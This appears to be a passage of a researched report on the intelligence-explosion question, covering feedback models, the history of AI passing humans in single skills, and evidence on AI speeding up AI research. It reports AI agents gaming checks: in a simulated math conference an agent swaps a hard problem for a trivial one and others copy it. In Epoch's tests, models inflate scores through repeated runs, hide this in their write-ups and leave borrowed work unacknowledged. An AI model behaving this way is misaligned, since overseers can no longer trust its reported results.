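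Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that growth through such rounds can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of their computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, so they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. But if each round takes at least one month, they can complete at most 48 in that time.

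Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the 0.2 case, the tenth doubling takes 1.7 months. If software improved only with each three-month run, every run would have to make it more than three times as efficient to keep up. Developers could partly get around this by improving a model after training or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how far these methods could go.

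Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth in an explosion would start at the pace set by human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens each round, settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. This could still be an enormous change, but a period of accelerating progress would be poor evidence that an explosion without limit was coming.

He also points out that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold gain in efficiency gives a company a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, so the problem with copies applies here too. The model may understate what would happen, because AI researchers could spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent rather than more efficient. But the equation gives no estimate of how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence.

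In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years. Three years is somewhat longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

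In one of their more dramatic scenarios, Davidson and Houlden go from 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed to 30 million superintelligent AIs that think at 120 times human speed. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

### What could slow the feedback

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same chips that the researchers run on. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve the problem by itself, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and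 for training runs by the same proportion.

It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Small tests may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model. But AI developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and more research might improve those predictions. Better judgment about which experiments to run would also save computing power. AI companies could help settle much of this dispute, since they know how often results from small experiments hold up in large ones.

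Tasks that AI cannot do create a similar limit. If people still had to do a tenth of the work on each new system, and could do it no faster than before, the whole process could become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. Davidson and other economists have modeled a world in which AI automates both software and hardware research. In their model, explosive growth was possible despite such bottlenecks, as long as automation kept advancing quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

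Data may also run short. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This partly works for AI research, because an AI can change a training method and measure whether the result improves. It works much less well in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

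Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that AI agents lack reliable checks against the real world more than they lack text. Their example is an agent that must find a supplier, compare prices, negotiate, pay and confirm delivery. If a purchase takes six steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53 percent of the time.

Physical work is slower still. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but a factory would need months or years to make it. That is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, where a company can use an improvement almost immediately. Even during an explosion in AI research, slow experiments could hold back other sciences. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence covers virtually all fields, so slow laboratory work could keep AI from meeting it even after AI had mastered all the work done on a computer.

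Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about what AI can learn from human writing. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much data, but with only science from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity without calculus or the concept of gravitation. If current systems can only recombine human concepts, an individual AI might get stuck near human level. It would then have to form new concepts by observing and experimenting, and the speed of physical processes would limit how fast it could do so.

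Developers also need a way to tell whether a superhuman system has really improved. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organized a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such tricks would make agents better at cheating rather than at mathematics. People can catch this while they still understand the work, but it gets harder as the work surpasses their understanding.

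### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad brings together several of these doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that AI will learn to improve its own intelligence, that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that it will end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues against it by citing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks in research, physical limits on computing, and the modest gains in ability that have come from enormous improvements in hardware.

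Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. He also finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe rapid progress without giving evidence that it will happen.

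*Rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, replies to Thorstad and other skeptics and argues that the hypothesis deserves more serious attention. In the feedback model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but growth still accelerates if the research workforce expands fast enough to compensate. The workforce usually doesn't expand that fast in ordinary industries, where a better product, such as a tractor, does not produce more engineers to work on the next one. Better AI software, however, does produce more AI researchers.

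This answers the claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible, but it does not show that one is likely. An explosion would require λ to stay above β through many doublings. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They also judge that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level an explosion would require, though newer systems are probably getting close.

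Thorstad's comparison of hardware with ability depends on how one measures ability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players, while computing power grew exponentially, which looks like a poor return. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating the same opponent, so a steady yearly gain in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so it is hard to say whether past returns have been good or bad.

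The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thorstad argues against sustained acceleration that leaves people orders of magnitude behind. Davidson and Houlden themselves think it unlikely that ten years of progress would fit into one. A burst that compressed three or four years of progress into one would fall well short of the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, but it could still put one company far ahead of the rest.

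### A model of criticality

The physicist's idea of a critical point offers another way to describe the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

- a is how strongly an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research.
- χ (chi) is the share of that benefit, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and use in a new system.
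- σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. For example, if a is 6, χ is one half and σ is 2, R is 1.5. R can pass 1 before AI reaches human level, and it falls again as progress gets harder.

Burtsev calculated how the strength of the feedback would affect the time from AGI to superintelligence.

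| Feedback strength (a) | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With feedback, the interval ranges from about 53 years to less than six months. Burtsev says these are not forecasts. He chose the values of a to illustrate different kinds of behavior, because no direct estimates of a exist. He set the no-feedback pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050, the median date in the more recent of two expert surveys he cites. The table is mainly useful for showing that feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one.

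The thresholds are also assumptions. Burtsev measures capability on a scale from 0, for today's AI, to 1, for the limit of the current approach, and places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, his formula gives 72 years between them. With the same assumptions about the technology, placing superintelligence at 0.7 would cut the gap to 32 years, and placing it at 0.9 would raise it to 192.

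In the fastest case, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to affect research, so the AGI contributes nothing to the research before superintelligence arrives. Systems below human level set off the acceleration, so a government that waited for AGI before responding would act only after the acceleration had begun.

Burtsev also models several competitors that learn from one another. In one scenario, three companies share their advances freely and none has an R above 1 on its own. Together they still pass the threshold, because an improvement at one company speeds up work at the others, which eventually speeds up work at the first. They take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive companies, even though the secretive ones put in more effort. These figures are also illustrative.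 An intelligence explosion could happen across a whole industry without any one company pulling away from its rivals, though Good's argument tends to treat the two as the same event.

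## The record: how long machines took to pass people in single skills

Burtsev's model doesn't forecast how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, and no general system has made that transition yet. But in several single skills, programs have gone from beginner level to far beyond the best person, and researchers can date that progress.

Human ability at a skill ranges from that of a beginner or average adult to that of the best person in the world. The first interval to measure is the time a machine takes to cross that range, and the second is the time it takes to go from matching the best person to far surpassing everyone. A long first interval would mean years of AI at roughly human level, while a short second interval would mean AI soon moved well past the best people.

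AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the history and future of AI, estimated how long machines took to pass people in several skills. In StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level. The table shows four other cases.

| Skill | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years to cross | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
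| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play by 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 656 rating points higher by 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | A new version won 89 of 100 games against the old one within five months |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower gains up to 2020 |

### Chess

Chess is the easiest case to measure because players have Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957 with the first program that could play a complete game. The roboticist Hans Moravec rated such a machine at about 800 points but gave no source. If he was right, machines spent almost no time below the human range, because they played like beginners as soon as they could play a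 complete game.

AI Impacts dates the point when machines passed the best human chess players to 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest rating any person had reached was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Many people would choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, but the weaker player sometimes wins a short match. With 2006 as the end date, machines took 49 years to cross the human range.

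The time is much shorter if the count starts later. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish list begins in 1984 with a chess computer rated at 1631 points. That is a little better than an average player, and machines took 22 more years to pass Kasparov's best rating. If they improved steadily between 1984 and 2006, they reached professional level around 1994, about 12 years before passing that rating. The crossing time is therefore 49, 22 or 12 years, depending on whether the count starts with a beginner, an average player or a professional.

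| Period | Rating at start and end | Years | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 27 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 22 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 14 | 47 |

Progress was somewhat slower after 2006 than in the two decades before, but it did not stop or jump when machines passed the best people. These figures are approximate because the Swedish testers used ordinary computers, whereas Deep Blue was purpose-built, and because people and programs earn their ratings mostly without playing each other.

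If "far beyond" means 400 rating points above Kasparov's best, the second interval lasted about seven years at the average pace of improvement after 2006. By 2020, programs were about 700 points above his best rating, a gap at which a person should expect to score less than 2 percent of the available points in games against them. Top players have learned from the programs too, but Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882, set in 2014, is only 31 points above Kasparov's best.

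Being first past human level in chess did not bring a lasting lead. Rybka was the top program in 2006, but by 2020 it was Stockfish, from a different team. However, chess programs do not design their successors, so this is weak evidence about a race in which the leader's AI does the research.

### Draughts and Go

In some skills, such as draughts, machines have little room to improve on the best people. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on American television in 1956 that could easily beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when he withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

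So no machine could beat a person who made no mistakes. A better program could beat ordinary players more often, but it could not outplay a near-perfect player by as much as chess programs outplay the best people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) says its dates are somewhat unreliable, because it found discrepancies in its main source, Wikipedia. The limit on how well draughts can be played does not depend on those dates. Nobody knows how far a machine could surpass the best people in skills such as running a company or planning an experiment.

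Go programs took decades to reach the level of the best human players, then only months to become much stronger. The first program dates from 1968, and programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, close to the 400 points that chess programs took about seven years to gain.

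Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that the May version's win in one match did not prove it was better than Ke Jie. But if that version would have beaten him in more than about 11 percent of games, the October version would have beaten him in more than half. Her argument assumes that a program's results against another program carry over to games against a person, which is roughly but not exactly true.

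The October version had learned entirely by playing against itself. When a program learns from its own games instead of mainly from human play, there is no particular reason for its improvement to slow at the level of the best person. Such training requires playing huge numbers of games quickly and knowing who won each one.

### Image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of pictures that researchers used for an annual contest. A program got five guesses at the category of each picture and succeeded if one was right. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 15.3 percent in 2012 and 4.5 percent in 2015.

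The human levels are much less solid than in chess. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the task, and the lower level is their median error of 19 percent. The upper level is the 5.1 percent error of a researcher who had practiced on a few hundred pictures. Nobody sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories as a profession, so there is no world champion to compare with, and a person with months of practice might have done better. The three-year crossing is therefore the time programs took to get from the level of a few volunteers to that of one well-prepared person. Programs that recognized simple images, such as LeNet in 1998, existed at least 14 years before programs reached the lower level.

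Many mistakes on the test also come from not knowing the right name. A person who recognizes a dog but not its breed is marked wrong, while a program may name one dog's breed correctly and mistake another dog for a rug. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study that accepted several labels per picture and separated living things from objects. The median person then got 99 percent right and the best model 95 percent.

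AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed models in practical uses of vision, even though the models did well on standard datasets. More than two years later, visual mistakes made up most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Machines had passed a person on a famous vision test in 2015 but still had not passed people at vision in general. A machine's first win on a benchmark can therefore come more than a decade before machines pass people in the skill itself.

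### Forecasting

Forecasting real events is a broader skill than playing a board game, because questions can be about an election, a company's sales or an epidemic. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Each team's forecast is the median or average of its members' forecasts. The score below is zero if the teams do equally well. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the professionals gave 22 percent more probability to what happened, for example 61 percent where the bots gave 50.

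| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Includes zero |

After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found no clear trend in the bots' results, so extrapolating from them would have predicted little change. About a year later, the professionals' lead over the bots had shrunk from 20 points to a quarter of a point. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found this remaining lead far too small to be statistically significant.

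A statistical tie does not prove that the bots and the professionals forecast equally well. Metaculus reported that in the spring the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot that season, but by summer only four did. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of the best ten.

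Results on ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, give a rough estimate of how long language models took to go from typical to top human skill at forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, by October 2025 they were more accurate than the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up. The change therefore took at least nine months, and longer if the models had passed the public well before October.

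Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

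Some skilled forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim, made a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with a company that makes forecasting AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how well it does on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often most want answers to these other kinds of questions.

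### From the school olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems worth 42 points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages. One of the systems, AlphaProof, had practiced by proving or disproving millions of problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It trained on each verified proof so that it could solve harder problems, much as Go systems train on games against themselves, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*.

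A year later a Google DeepMind (2025) model read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Five students got full marks that year, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). In July 2026 models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. An American investor tried the problems on four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

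Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, but the Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved since 1859. It is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

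In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had found new results about the zeros. Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 other instances of itself to check them. Its human supervisors did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that he saw no way for these approaches to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

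Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Within a week, Anthropic staff working with Claude had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter version also passed every check in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

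Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different arguments that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He had also noticed that a result OpenAI published on October 6 resembled part of an older method. The work took about six weeks from then. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me", and it supplied arguments from fields in which he has little expertise. He released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of AI, but readers must still rely on the Lean version for thirteen statements.

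This does not clearly show whether Claude has passed the best mathematicians. Claude helped prove something that no person had managed to prove in 167 years, but it had failed on its own in August. Alpöge's guidance is the obvious difference, though OpenAI's result was also new and Claude may have improved in between. Genewein and colleagues' stricter standard for superintelligence requires that human help no longer improve the result, and the proof does not meet that standard if Alpöge's guidance was necessary.

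AI went from a silver medal to this proof in 28 months. Counting from 2020, when GPT-3 was still unreliable at arithmetic, language models took more than six years. Experts and forecasters did not expect the proof so soon. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

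### Skills missing from the record

Machines seem to have passed people much faster in the recent cases than in draughts, chess and Go. This may be partly because a general language model need not start as a beginner when someone first tries it on a new skill. But the list of cases mostly includes skills in which machines have already caught up, so it is not a fair sample.

Suppose machines reached beginner level at ten skills in 2010, and take five years to cross the human range in five of them and forty years in the other five. A researcher who looked only at completed crossings in 2026 would conclude that crossing takes five years, but the average across all ten skills is 22.5 years.

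Vision would be one of the slow cases if researchers counted practical use rather than ImageNet scores. Driving has also been slow. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a contest run by the American military, but Waymo did not open fully driverless taxis to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Most adults learn to drive in a few months. Driving is hard to automate fully because rare situations matter so much, and a car that gets one junction in a hundred wrong is useless as a taxi.

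The skills in the record also tend to have clear scores. A game has a winner, a computer can check a proof, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Clear scores make progress easy to date, and they also make it easier to achieve, because a program can practice against them. Skills such as managing a team or comforting a patient have no such score. Even where scores exist, they may cover only part of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that on some tasks researchers had compared programs only with experts, so there is no way to tell when the programs passed beginners.

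Machines can pass people in one skill after another without passing them in everything. Chess programs have been better than any person for about twenty years, and none is any closer to being an AGI. AGI requires the skills that machines learn last, so the time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how fast those skills keep improving. The quick gains in Go and the slower ones in chess are therefore poor guides to that interval.

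The record could also make the interval look too long. Human researchers set the pace throughout all the older cases, so games provide almost no evidence about what happens when AI does the research.

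## Experiments and company data on AI doing AI research

More direct evidence on what happens when AI does part of the research has appeared since 2025. Some comes from controlled tests, in which outsiders give people or AI systems a task and measure the result. These tests cover only a small piece of research, but they can show what would have happened without AI. The rest comes from the AI companies, which have begun to publish figures on their own progress. These figures cover the whole research process, but each company chooses which ones to release, and there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare it with.

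### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known early experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they already knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

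That slowdown is now out of date. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and programmers who know a project thoroughly have less to gain from help than newcomers do. METR (2026) published newer data in February. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks in about 18 percent less time with AI, although the range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits saved about 4 percent, again with a range that included zero. Both figures are probably too low because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, a problem that makes such experiments harder to run as AI gets more useful.

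The programmers' misjudgment may matter more today than the slowdown. If experienced people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, employees' estimates of their own gains deserve little weight without other evidence.

### Agents with a whole project to do

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test AI agents on the whole research process, from having an idea to analyzing the results, rather than on programming alone. Each agent had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the result with a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had never seen that paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

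On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from luck. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after correcting for both. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones that were already part of Sol's knowledge. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary a little by chance, so the best of many runs will look like progress even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own repeats out entirely. A person would have had to check everything, using up some of the time an artificial researcher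 is supposed to save.

Epoch then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models evidently had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

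The comparison covers only one technique, and it sets a high bar for the agents because Epoch chose a published success, while most human projects never produce anything as good. A fairer standard would be the results of several human teams with the same starting point and budget, which might also have fallen well short.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published, so the agents could not have memorized them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such cases are worth studying because most tests of AI research use tasks on which success is easy to check, while success in much of research is not. Agents now make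 progress on many of the easily checked tasks.

Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. The judges had also worked on the questions themselves, which could have made them less receptive to a different approach. Still, as in Epoch's study, the agents could write and run the code but did not produce research that an expert would accept.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures suggest a much larger effect. METR's *Notes* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Merged code has passed whatever review the company requires, so this is better evidence than the amount of code written. *Notes* also reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in a well-known benchmark.

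Kwa, who led METR's work on time horizons, argued that the figure implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can do. The calculation depends on how well code can make up for other work. If coding is half of a researcher's job, and the two halves can partly replace each other in the way economists often assume, then eight times as much code means about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as much research.

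If the two halves cannot replace each other at all, the figure is puzzling. A researcher who no longer had to spend any time on code could do twice as much of everything else, which would require only twice as much code. Eight times as much would mean most of the extra code added little. It might go into nonessential tools, or into testing ideas a researcher would previously have dismissed. One reader who replied to Kwa was testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

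Much AI research also involves waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes 20 days, of which a researcher spends five writing code, five planning and interpreting results, and ten waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI doubled the speed of coding, the project would take 17.5 days, so research would go 14 percent faster. If AI wrote the code instantly, research would go 33 percent faster. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the ten days of waiting would remain, so research would go at most twice as fast. The researcher could start another project while waiting, but if the chips were already busy, the new experiments would only lengthen the queue.

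Choosing experiments better, or running smaller ones, could ease this limit, although small experiments can mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only at the small scale might abandon it.

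### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has also let METR examine its overall progress. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

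Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. It described this as an improvement on well-specified tasks and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

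The estimate depends on which models the analyst includes and what line they fit to the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes how it rose as the data came to include newer internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by somewhat faster growth also fits well.

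| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on a Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's growth rate after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

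METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

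Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which fits its claim to investors that its methods give it a lead.

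Anthropic's public and private accounts differed slightly even before the assessment. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

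Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

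Anthropic has had reasons at different times to give both higher and lower figures. Higher figures suggest fast progress, which appeals to investors, while a figure below two keeps the company under its own threshold. An outside estimate is therefore useful, even with most of the evidence missing.

### From faster progress back to faster researchers

If progress really has doubled because of AI, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a METR researcher but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

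Effective compute grows through both more chips and better methods. If methods have supplied 60 percent of the growth and chips 40 percent, and chips keep adding the same amount each year, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no more computing power for experiments than it would have had anyway, researchers' work has to go about seven times as fast (2.7 squared).

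Cotra estimates a range of four to nine for this step, then raises it to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She compares the result to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Ten times as many staff would accomplish less, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

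Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. This agreement only weakly supports her estimate, because programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the wording could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

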